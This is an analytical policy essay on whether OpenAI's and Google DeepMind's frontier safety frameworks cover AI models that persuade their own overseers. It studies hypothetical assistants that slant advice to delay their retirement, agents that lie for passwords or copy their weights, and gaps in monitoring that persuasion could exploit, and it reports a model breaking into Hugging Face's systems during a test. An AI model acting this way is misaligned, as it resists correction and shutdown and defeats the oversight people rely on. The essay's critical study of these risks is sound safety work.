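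Mowshowitz replies that a remedy that exists in theory doesn't help if people no longer want to use it, and persuasion can take away that wish. He writes that you might be unable to undo or stop the harm "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to." He thinks this problem starts well below version 1's Critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone of anything.

OpenAI's wording allows for this reply. OpenAI counts a harm as irremediable when there is a "lack of feasible measures to remediate", and a measure is arguably not feasible if everyone with the authority to take it has decided against it. But people who haven't been persuaded often have some authority themselves, or can appeal to someone with authority. Mowshowitz's reply therefore works only if the model has persuaded the people who could correct the error, and keeps them persuaded for long enough.

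Propaganda rarely achieves this in a country with a free press and competitive elections. A party may mislead half the voters, but the other half, the opposition and the courts don't depend on its version of events and have reasons to keep contradicting it. The risk is greater in a country where one group controls the newspapers, the courts and the AI systems people consult. But much of the effect there comes from the group's power, so a less persuasive model might serve it nearly as well.

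A developer's decision about its own model involves far fewer people. Suppose five managers can each order the retirement of a faulty assistant, and the assistant has an 80 per cent chance of talking any one of them out of it. If they decide independently, it persuades all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But if all five rely on one report written by the assistant, and accept or reject it together, its chance may be close to 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why independent judgement matters so much here, perhaps more than the model's persuasive skill.

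Time can help or hurt. People change jobs, and the next director may never have used the assistant and may read the fault reports with fresh eyes. Customers who suffer from the fault will keep complaining, whatever the assistant tells the managers, and a rival company will gladly advertise a product without the fault. But the assistant is still there to answer each new complaint, and if the new director asks it to brief her on the dispute, its account will influence how she reads the reports. Some beliefs also go untested for a long time. Managers can easily check a claim that customers will leave by retiring the assistant in one region, but a claim that it would behave well with wider permissions may look true until it misuses them.

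Persuasion can do irreversible damage even if it wears off within an hour. If an agent persuades an engineer to give it a password and then copies itself to a server abroad, she can't undo the copying by changing her mind that afternoon. This case supports the critics even if Mowshowitz is wrong that persuaded people won't want to undo the harm. But the irreversible step is the copying, which OpenAI could watch for and try to block by technical means without measuring how the agent persuaded her.

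His reply is therefore convincing where a few people hold the relevant authority, keep talking to the model and have little independent information. As he says, that can happen without a superhuman persuader. His reply is much less convincing as a general claim about society, where too many people would have to be wrong in the same direction for too long. OpenAI's criterion suits persuasion across society, and OpenAI seems to have considered only that case when applying it.

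### What solutions at the level of society could reach

OpenAI's remaining argument was that many of the problems of AI persuasion need systemic or societal solutions. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle what to do about the other problems. The argument is strong for propaganda, because a company can close a propagandist's account but can't make voters more sceptical, oblige social media platforms to label fakes, or control what other developers release.

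OpenAI's examples were content provenance and state laws on it. A provenance record shows where a piece of content came from and whether someone altered it, which helps when people would otherwise mistake the source. It might stop an agent from passing off a cloned voice as a colleague's, if the people who receive the call can check it. But the product manager who asks her assistant whether to retire it already knows she is talking to an AI system. She would learn nothing from a label on its answer, and the answer may still be slanted.

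Usage policies, including the limits on political campaigning and lobbying, apply to customers, not to the model itself. They might cover a person who uses a model to organise a political campaign on the model's behalf, but they don't forbid a customer to be fond of the model and write to the developer.

OpenAI's investigators look for people who hide who they are or what they want. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. The investigators followed AI-generated social media posts to a website with copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences.

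This work is useful, and it shows that the company can act on misuse without a persuasion threshold. But a misaligned assistant wouldn't need fake accounts or a fake institute, because it would be talking to real customers who had come to it with questions. The investigators could adapt their methods to a new kind of monitoring, aimed at the model instead of its users. They could search large numbers of conversations for signs that the model slants its answers when its own future comes up.

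The Model Spec goes further than any of these measures because it governs the model's own behaviour. Under the current version, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, models should support oversight, correction and attempts to shut them down, and report signs of misalignment. They should also not get round restrictions by delegation or indirect action, which would seem to rule out asking a person to do what the model may not. If someone wants to make a decision the model judges foolish, it should warn them and then let them go ahead. A model that followed all these rules could not campaign for people to keep it running.

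A misaligned model, however, may not follow the Model Spec, so someone still has to test whether a given model does. *How we measure alignment* lists five kinds of failure that OpenAI tested for in GPT-6.2, including misleading users about obstacles that prevent the model from completing a task, getting around restrictions, and breaking Model Spec principles. None of the five is specifically about persuading people to serve the model's ends, though breaking Model Spec principles is broad enough to include it. These tests measure how a model tends to behave, which addresses the critics' worry more directly than any ban on political campaigning. They don't measure how well the model could persuade people if it tried.

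Other institutional measures might address the critics' worry better than those OpenAI mentioned. A company could require two people to approve any extension of a model's permissions, and forbid both from consulting that model about it. A regulator could require an outside auditor to see the fault reports before a developer could postpone retiring a model. These measures would keep somebody's judgement independent, which the example of the five managers suggests is worth protecting. But many of the important decisions happen inside the developer, often before release, so the developer would have to put many of these measures in place itself.

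### The harmful manipulation entry of 2026

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's published safety policies as harmful manipulation, one of four kinds of risk covered by a new Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, including a Californian law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applied the relevant parts of it. However, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has no category for manipulation, so there was no relevant part to apply to that risk.

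OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk as stemming from the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Read literally, this could include a misaligned model that manipulates its overseers, but the examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. OpenAI also writes of the "use of model capabilities" to conduct these campaigns, which suggests that a person is using the model.

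The document has a much lower bar for harm than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It counts risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI can therefore list manipulation here without contradicting its earlier view that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria. Listing it shows that OpenAI considers manipulation serious enough to report on under these legal requirements, but not that the company has changed that view.

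The entry on harmful manipulation gives little practical detail. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to this one. It sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and, more tentatively, loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and explains that harmful manipulation is new as a systemic risk area. The legal category may be new, but OpenAI had published four levels of persuasion in December 2023 and could have started from those.

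OpenAI reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when it decides whether the remaining danger from a model is acceptable. Manipulation has no tiers, so OpenAI has nothing to compare a model with. It says that measures such as monitoring after deployment may deal with manipulation risks better than testing before deployment.

Relying on monitoring after deployment rather than laboratory tests is sensible for influence operations, because investigators learn more from watching real accounts than from guessing what a propagandist might do, and they can ban the accounts they find. It makes less sense for a model that manipulates the people deciding whether to release it, because they make that decision before the monitoring begins.

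The entry therefore doesn't answer the critics' objection. Its definition could cover a misaligned model, but its examples and main safeguard concern propaganda. The framework also covers some internally deployed models that might circumvent oversight, and OpenAI might use that provision against a model that talked staff into relaxing their supervision, but the framework doesn't connect the provision with manipulation.

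OpenAI has since announced changes that could matter more to the critics than this entry. In August 2026, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and promised stronger monitoring throughout development and earlier safeguards for alignment and security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The monitoring would begin early enough to catch a model manipulating OpenAI's own staff, if the monitors examine what the model says to people as well as what it does with its tools.

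## Whether OpenAI's remaining categories cover the gap

A misaligned model that wins over an engineer gains little until it uses her help for something, such as taking computing power, switching off a monitor or copying itself. OpenAI's framework already covers several of those acts. The company's best reply to its critics is therefore probably that persuasion is only a means, and that it watches for misaligned models and for the damage they might do.

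The reply works only if the remaining categories cover a model that acts through people, and if OpenAI must respond when it finds one.

### What each category covers

Five categories in version 2 bear on the critics' worry. In the table, OpenAI's own wording appears in quotation marks.

| Category | What it covers | Does it mention influencing people? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (Tracked) | Developing tools and carrying out operations for cyberdefence or cyberattack | No | At High: strict security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. At Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
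| AI Self-improvement (Tracked) | Speeding up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable | No, though at Critical OpenAI mentions human control of the model | At High: strict security controls only. At Critical: the same halt |
| Long-range Autonomy (Research) | Carrying out, without human direction, a long series of actions that could realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack | Yes: "successful social engineering attacks when needed" | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
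| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (Research) | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources, and committing crimes that together cause severe harm | No | OpenAI turns it into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards (Research) | Acting against the safeguards on the model, for instance by colluding with AI overseers or planting flaws in safety code | In part: "deception" | A case for the safeguards that holds up against what OpenAI has found, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |

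Long-range Autonomy comes closest to the critics' worry. In that category, OpenAI recognises that an autonomous attack may depend on getting a person to do something, for instance when a model phones a help desk to have a password reset. Version 1 put tests for social engineering under persuasion, so Long-range Autonomy retains a small part of the old category. But the person matters only as a step in the attack. A tester would check whether the model can finish the attack, so a model that did so by purely technical means would score as well as one that persuaded the help desk.

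Deception, which OpenAI lists under Undermining Safeguards, covers the coding agent that lies to an engineer to get a password, at least if the password protects something the agent isn't supposed to reach. It is a worse fit for the popular assistant that got its retirement postponed by slanting its answers. Everything that assistant told its users may have been true, and a retirement date is not obviously a safeguard. OpenAI's examples of safeguards are AI overseers and safety code, though one could argue that the power to replace a faulty model is the most basic safeguard a developer has.

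The aims that critics attribute to a persuasive model, such as gaining resources and staying in use, appear almost word for word under Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. OpenAI limits this category to models that do these things without using any capability it tracks elsewhere, so a model that breaks into a server falls under cybersecurity instead. Since OpenAI doesn't track persuasion, a model that survived by persuading people could fall within the category. However, the model would also have to be able to commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, and persuading customers to write letters of complaint is not a crime.

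OpenAI therefore accounted for models that trick people, but none of the five entries mentions a model that argues openly for its own interests.

### When OpenAI would respond

For Undermining Safeguards and Long-range Autonomy, OpenAI would act only on a model that is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category. A model that is very good at deceiving its testers would therefore trigger no response under Undermining Safeguards if it were mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research.

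The condition makes sense for a capability that matters only because it could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. If a model has no dangerous capability that needs a safeguard, its ability to undermine safeguards poses little threat.

OpenAI lists these measures only as potential responses, even for a model that meets the condition. It is also unclear whether OpenAI must write the misalignment report for every model at High or only for those that have shown long-range autonomy. The wording suggests that High alone is enough. If so, OpenAI could complete the report by showing that the model can't act autonomously, which it accepts as one argument for a model's safety.

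OpenAI can also directly require safeguards against misalignment at a Tracked Category's High level, but Stein-Perlman noticed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it does so only for cybersecurity. A model at High for biology needs security controls and safeguards against misuse, while one at High for self-improvement needs only the security controls. This is odd, because OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly out of concern for human control. Such a model would work daily with the people who build its successors, and few other models would have a better opportunity to influence them. Stein-Perlman also complained that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so a fairly weak report might be enough.

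Autonomous Replication and Adaptation has no such condition. But OpenAI would respond there by amending its own framework, and the new Tracked Category wouldn't constrain any model until OpenAI had written thresholds and chosen safeguards. OpenAI didn't say what finding would lead it to begin this work.

### A persuasive model below High

Suppose OpenAI gives an older model extra training in conversation. Ten engineers each refuse to widen the model's permissions when a colleague asks them to. After an hour of talking with the model, eight of them agree. The model is poor at hacking, weak in biology and not much help with AI research.

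Version 2 might not require new tests. In a footnote, OpenAI says that a model fine-tuned from a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion, so it doesn't have to treat the eight engineers as such a reason. If it does run its tests, the model scores low in all three Tracked Categories, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action. The trial might count as evidence of Undermining Safeguards, especially if the model lied, but OpenAI hasn't promised to respond to such evidence for a model below High.

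OpenAI's leaders could hold the model back anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But version 2 would not require the leaders to hold back a model that was merely persuasive.

OpenAI could reply that this is the right result. The model has obtained wider permissions but can't do much with them, since it can't break into a well-defended system or speed up AI research. A developer that restricted it as tightly as a model with first-rate hacking skills would be guarding against a danger it doesn't pose. This reply works for most such models.

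It is weaker if the persuaded people supply the skills that the model lacks. One of the eight engineers may be an excellent hacker, or have access to a more capable model. OpenAI also does not seem to believe that severe harm always requires a tracked capability, because its entry on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation describes severe harm by a model that uses none. Still, the path from eight persuaded engineers to thousands of deaths is long, and a sceptic could fairly ask for more detail before accepting it.

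It is also unusual for a model to be very persuasive but below High in every remaining category. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, and a model that can win an argument with an engineer about permissions has to understand a good deal about computer systems. Such a model would more likely be a specialised product, such as a companion or a sales assistant, than a developer's best model.

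### The same model at High in cybersecurity

Suppose the model is equally persuasive but can also automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It then reaches High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's obligations change substantially even though the model is no better at persuading engineers.

OpenAI must first apply strict security controls. It designed them mainly to stop thieves and disloyal employees, but some would also hinder a persuasive model. For example, OpenAI says that staff should have only the access their jobs require, and that several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure. A model trying to get wider permissions might have to persuade more than one engineer.

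How much a two-approval rule helps depends on how persuasive the model is. If two engineers decide independently and the model has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each one, it gets both approvals only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the chance is 80 per cent, as in the example, it gets both 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). OpenAI therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the model's persuasive skill to know how much protection an approval rule provides. The same is true of any safeguard that relies on people the model could talk out of applying it, which is a problem for the reply that persuasion is only a means.

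Before large-scale internal deployment, OpenAI must also show that a misaligned model could not get round human control and do severe harm. It can use any of five kinds of argument, alone or together, so long as they cover every plausible route to the harm that it knows of. Persuasion affects them differently:

- **Lack of autonomous capability.** OpenAI may argue that the model can't carry out tasks by itself. This doesn't address a model that gets a person to carry them out.
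- **System architecture.** OpenAI may restrict the model's credentials and internet access. That works for as long as the people who set the restrictions keep them in place.
- **Oversight.** A monitoring system can flag the model's actions and require a person to approve them. OpenAI suggests checking that people with the right expertise understand such flags and act on them before significant harm occurs. It could run this check while the model argues its case to the reviewer, but it doesn't mention doing so.
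- **Value alignment and instruction alignment.** OpenAI may show that the model behaves well in unfamiliar situations, or follows its instructions reliably. It counts deception, scheming and lying to appease a user as evidence against this. A model that really met these standards would have no wish to manipulate its engineers.

A careful writer of such a report would therefore have good reason to consider persuasion, and OpenAI could use this part of the framework against the danger the critics describe. But OpenAI didn't list persuasion among the things to check, and it offers its examples of safeguards only as illustrations. If nobody tests how well the model persuades people, the writer will have no test results on persuasion to include.

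The persuasive model could also fall outside the requirement. OpenAI doesn't define large-scale internal deployment, so a pilot with ten engineers may not count. For deployment to customers, the cybersecurity category calls for safeguards against misuse, though the response under Long-range Autonomy might still require a report on misalignment. The requirement also concerns severe harm from cyberattacks, so it would not cover an assistant that persuaded managers to keep it in service for another three months, unless someone could show how the delay might lead to an attack.

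### OpenAI's threshold declarations

When OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025, it said that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. The responses triggered by a High rating were therefore mostly plans for the future.

That began to change in July 2025, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biological and chemical capability. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. A High rating in any Tracked Category triggers the conditional responses. The cybersecurity category also has its own requirement, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. This began to apply on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI also rated later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol as High,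 and by 1 September it had named Astra its first Critical model. According to OpenAI, Astra can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The conditional responses now apply to OpenAI's leading models. If one of these models were very good at deceiving its overseers, version 2 would call for safeguards that still worked despite that ability. OpenAI's position is therefore stronger than when its critics first wrote, and the persuasive model below the High threshold no longer resembles the company's best systems.

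But skill at biology and hacking, not persuasion, triggered these responses. They protect OpenAI against a persuasive model only because the same models happen to have those skills. The company could lose that protection without deciding anything about persuasion, for instance by raising its thresholds once defences had improved, or by building a conversational model with little technical skill.

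The Critical rating also shows how incomplete the framework is. Version 2 commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it rated Astra Critical while still using the April 2025 text. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in training OpenAI's latest models for deployment. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold, as was a significant share of the other work on Astra, which could resume only after it met stricter security requirements. An outsider can hardly tell whether this amounted to the halt OpenAI had promised. But the company did delay its own work because of the rating, and it would have had no comparable reason to do so for a model that was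 merely persuasive.

Safeguards that depend on a rating can fail when a company underestimates its model. In July of the same summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If OpenAI can misjudge a model's hacking ability, which it tests extensively, it could presumably also misjudge persuasion, which is harder to measure and has no threshold.

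### The loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on how the company meets Californian and EU law, treats loss of control as its own category. The critics' concern would presumably fall under that category, since the document lists harmful manipulation separately and gives propaganda as an example of it.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control is broader than usual and includes autonomous conduct by the model that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Extortion is a way of influencing people, so the definition covers an assistant that threatens to publish an engineer's private emails unless she keeps it running. The definition would be harder to apply to an assistant that flattered her into doing so.

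OpenAI sets out three tiers based on how autonomous a model is, how well it deceives, and how likely it is to do things nobody has authorised.

| Tier | What the model can do | OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks reliably, but below the level of an expert, and deceive people in narrow situations where testers prompt it to | Realising that it is in a test when prompted, and subtly underperforming when told to |
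| 2 | Match an expert on long, complex tasks, and reliably evade many methods of detection | Planting hidden flaws in software that survive expert review, and exploiting gaps in monitoring |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects, with such stealth that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control | Carrying out long plans undetected, and acquiring resources against active countermeasures |

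None of the tiers mentions persuading, recruiting or pressuring people. The closest example is software flaws that survive expert review, where a model fools a human reviewer. But the model does this by hiding the flaw in the code, and doesn't need to communicate with the reviewer.

All three tiers concern how well a model can hide. That makes sense for a model that plans to escape, because staff who noticed the plan would stop it. But a model that relies on persuasion doesn't always need to hide. The faulty assistant told its users openly that replacing it would be inconvenient, and the managers who postponed its retirement knew about the fault. Monitors could have read all of those conversations without finding any attempt to evade them.

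A very persuasive model might reach the third tier by a route OpenAI didn't describe. It could acquire resources despite active countermeasures by persuading the people in charge of those countermeasures. A tester could include such cases. However, a model that was good at persuasion but only moderately good at software would not reach even the second tier, for which OpenAI requires expert-level work on complex tasks.

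The tiers also commit OpenAI to less than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't attach particular safeguards to each tier. It also calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. So this document somewhat extends OpenAI's coverage of deceptive models but barely changes its coverage of persuasive ones.

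### Version 2 after the summer of 2026

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, and said its new approach would extend beyond the current one and bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. It had apparently not released a new version by December 2026, although it promised in version 2 to review the text at least once a year. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

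OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, a term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for a full, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice, and in November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage of development to the next.

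These announcements change the conditional structure of version 2 by tying monitoring to a model's general capability and its access to tools, so monitoring doesn't require a High rating in a particular category. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. By November, OpenAI said that it monitored frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

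In the monitoring described in the August announcement, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

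This could catch some persuasion. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article about the November announcement on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that models used inside OpenAI can reach the company's code and the messaging service Slack. If an agent asks an engineer on Slack to turn off its monitor, the message is an action the investigators can examine, and it looks very much like an attempt to defeat a safeguard.

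An agent can send a message praising its own project and asking for more computing power without theft or unauthorised access, and employees send such messages all the time. According to IT之家, OpenAI's monitoring of internal use concentrates on models that bypass security restrictions or leak sensitive information. An alert within half an hour suits a sudden breach better than a slow change in someone's judgement, where each message may look harmless and only the pattern over several months is concerning.

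Outside evaluators may go further than OpenAI's own categories. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo's work is the most relevant here because it will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

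Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that hard tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning about it would be detectable. These claims concern what models tend to do, and they don't depend on a capability threshold. If a model secretly manipulated staff to protect itself, that would presumably count as subversion.

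There are two reasons not to expect this to help much with persuasion. First, Apollo will look for covert behaviour, but a model can persuade people openly. Second, Apollo may publish information from its discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but the restriction still matters because employees would be the main witnesses if a model had persuaded them, and some of them might not realise that it had.

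### Coverage at the end of 2026

OpenAI now has a fairly good answer to the case of the coding agent that lies to an engineer to get a password. Version 2 covers the deception and requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The monitoring introduced since August applies to any frontier model acting as an agent with tools, whatever its cybersecurity rating. These measures cover this agent, though they may fail, as OpenAI's safeguards did in July.

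The framework covers the assistant that slants its advice much less well. The assistant doesn't need tools, so the monitoring that OpenAI requires for models with tools may not apply to it, although OpenAI says it monitors most other settings too. If investigators do read its conversations, they will look for four kinds of behaviour, and it shows none of them. The loss-of-control tiers don't describe it. No Tracked Category measures what it is good at, and Undermining Safeguards fits only if the power to retire a model counts as a safeguard.

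The Model Spec, where OpenAI moved persuasion in 2025, comes closer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October revision kept a firm rule that the model should treat questions objectively. The model may adopt a point of view if a user asks for one, but not because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. A model that left out its own faults when advising its managers to keep it would break this rule. OpenAI can also use adherence to the Model Spec as part of its argument that a model at High is safe. But the framework doesn't require the company to check whether the model still follows the rules when its own future is at stake.

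OpenAI could close much of this gap without bringing back version 1's thresholds. It could add persuasion of staff and users to the examples under Undermining Safeguards, or make persuasion a Research Category with the same response, as o3 recommended to Mowshowitz. In April 2025 such a change would have triggered no safeguards, because OpenAI didn't consider any of its models capable enough to pose severe risks. It would have an immediate effect now because Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards, including those that consist of an engineer saying no, hold up against whatever persuasive ability its testers found in Astra.

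## How Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU code place manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Google DeepMind listed it as a form of misuse, which shows that a company can have a manipulation category and still leave out a model that persuades people for its own ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no manipulation category, but it considers manipulation when assessing whether a misaligned model could do serious damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists manipulation and loss of control as separate risks.

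### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 22 September 2025, introduced harmful manipulation level 1. This is one of the company's Critical Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model could, without precautions, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches level 1 when it can, through its conversations with people, "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and when one could reasonably expect severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

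This wording fits the critics' objection fairly well. It covers influence that builds up over a series of conversations, which is how an assistant would win over a manager who uses it every day. It also doesn't require a model to sway a whole country, as OpenAI's old High level did. A developer could treat its own decisions about releasing and retiring models as a high-stakes context, and test whether a model can influence the people who make those decisions.

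The limitation arises because Google DeepMind placed the level under misuse, where manipulation is one of three kinds, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Misuse means that "threat actors" exploit a model that Google has deployed or that someone has stolen. No threat actor is involved when an assistant plays on a retired man's fondness for it to get him to write to the developer.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the level in the same terms, as a response to models that "could be misused" to change beliefs and behaviour. It discussed misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down under a separate heading. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* covered both additions and noted that OpenAI had removed persuasion earlier that year, but it didn't connect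 the two dangers either.

Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory. It says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that the level may change substantially, but it kept the definition unchanged in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. A model that reaches this level must still meet the same conditions as one that reaches the level for weapons or cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has therefore gone further than OpenAI, which also describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory but has set no level.

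### The reasons for modest security

For each Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights against theft and tampering, based on a scale devised by RAND. For manipulation, it recommended security level 2 in version 3.0 and 2+ in version 3.1. The plus means extra protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Weapons and cyberattacks also get 2+, while the two capability levels for automating AI research get security levels 3 and 4.

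Google DeepMind doesn't think manipulation justifies security measures that would substantially hinder innovation, because the harm develops more slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. OpenAI's criterion about whether people can still remedy a harm relies on similar considerations. But Google DeepMind treats slow harm as a reason for lighter security, whereas OpenAI, if that criterion decided the matter, treated it as a reason to leave persuasion out of its framework altogether.

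Both of Google DeepMind's reasons are about propaganda. They don't apply to a model that persuades an engineer to copy its weights to an outside server. That harm could happen quickly, and newspapers and opposition parties can't argue against a conversation they don't know about.

The recommended security would still help somewhat. An engineer who leaks the weights is an insider threat no matter who gave her the idea. Google DeepMind's suggested measures for level 2+ include background checks and teams dedicated to insider risk. A background check would probably find nothing, since she didn't intend to leak anything until she talked to the model, but a team that watches for unusual copying might catch her.

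### What the misuse label leaves out

Google DeepMind divides its precautions into security mitigations, which protect a model's weights, and deployment mitigations, which limit what people can do with the model or what it does. For manipulation and the other misuse levels, it requires deployment mitigations only when it releases a model outside the company. It explicitly exempts internal deployment and further development.

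Suppose a new model passes the manipulation level six months before its planned release, when Google staff are already using it for research and planning. Google DeepMind would have to make sure the weights were secure enough. The misuse rules would not require the company to limit the model's conversations with staff, even if those staff would decide whether to release it.

Google DeepMind might not know that a model had passed a critical level, because the full assessment of a new frontier model is due before its first external deployment. Employees may have worked with the model for months by then. The company says that it manages risk throughout development, and it sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. But the fixed deadline for the full assessment suits a danger that begins when customers use the model.

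Google DeepMind concluded that background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with insiders who might misuse a model, so it saw no need for more at this stage. That conclusion concerns employees with bad intentions, but an honest employee who trusts the model's advice too much would pass the background check and have legitimate access.

The safeguards that Google DeepMind suggests for misuse also assume that a person is misusing the model. They include moderating accounts, verifying users, and finding and fixing jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. None of these would stop a model from manipulating people without being asked. Safety training is a partial exception, because a model trained to refuse requests for manipulative messages may also be less likely to manipulate people unprompted.

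The difference matters most when Google DeepMind compares a model with its competitors. In judging whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This is sensible for misuse. If nine out of ten propagandists would switch to the rival model, withholding Google's would stop only one. But another company's persuasive model does nothing to protect Google's engineers from being misled by their own. A developer that relied on this comparison could therefore be right about the propaganda risk and still approve a model without assessing the danger the critics describe.

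### Google DeepMind's separate level for stealth

Google DeepMind deals with misaligned models in another part of the framework. In version 3.0 it described this part as illustrative and attached no conditions to it. In version 3.1 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe, one of which covers stealth and situational awareness.

A model reaches this level if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including in high-risk internal deployments. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

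High-risk internal deployments are uses by Google employees that could enable a severe threat. Google DeepMind's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. A coding agent that works on monitoring software would clearly qualify. An assistant that advises a product manager on whether to retire the assistant itself probably would not, although its advice might affect which model millions of people use.

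The definition doesn't mention persuasion, but one could argue that a model gets round oversight when it talks a reviewer into approving something, just as when it disables a log. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at the research organisation GovAI calls the definition "notably vague" and finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. An evaluator could therefore test persuasion under this heading, but one who tested only for hidden actions would also have complied.

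The assessment may consider a model's capabilities as well as its tendencies, so Google DeepMind could include its manipulation test results. It would do this only for a model that had reached the stealth level for other reasons. A very persuasive model that hid nothing would not reach that level.

### The case for treating manipulation as misuse

Google DeepMind's arrangement has advantages over OpenAI's. It requires the company to measure manipulation, and staff working on misalignment can use the results of tests that measure how far a model can change people's behaviour. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had built a set of tests that includes studies with human participants. OpenAI has no threshold that would require such work before a release.

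A developer could also defend the division of labour by arguing that the category should be designed around propagandists, because they already exist and have money, while a model that campaigns on its own behalf is still largely a prediction. Employees are fewer than customers, know more about the model, and answer to managers who can restrict their access. The developer is therefore more likely to find out if a model tries to persuade an employee of something harmful than if it tries to persuade an anonymous customer. If the model hides its attempts, they fall under the separate level for stealth.

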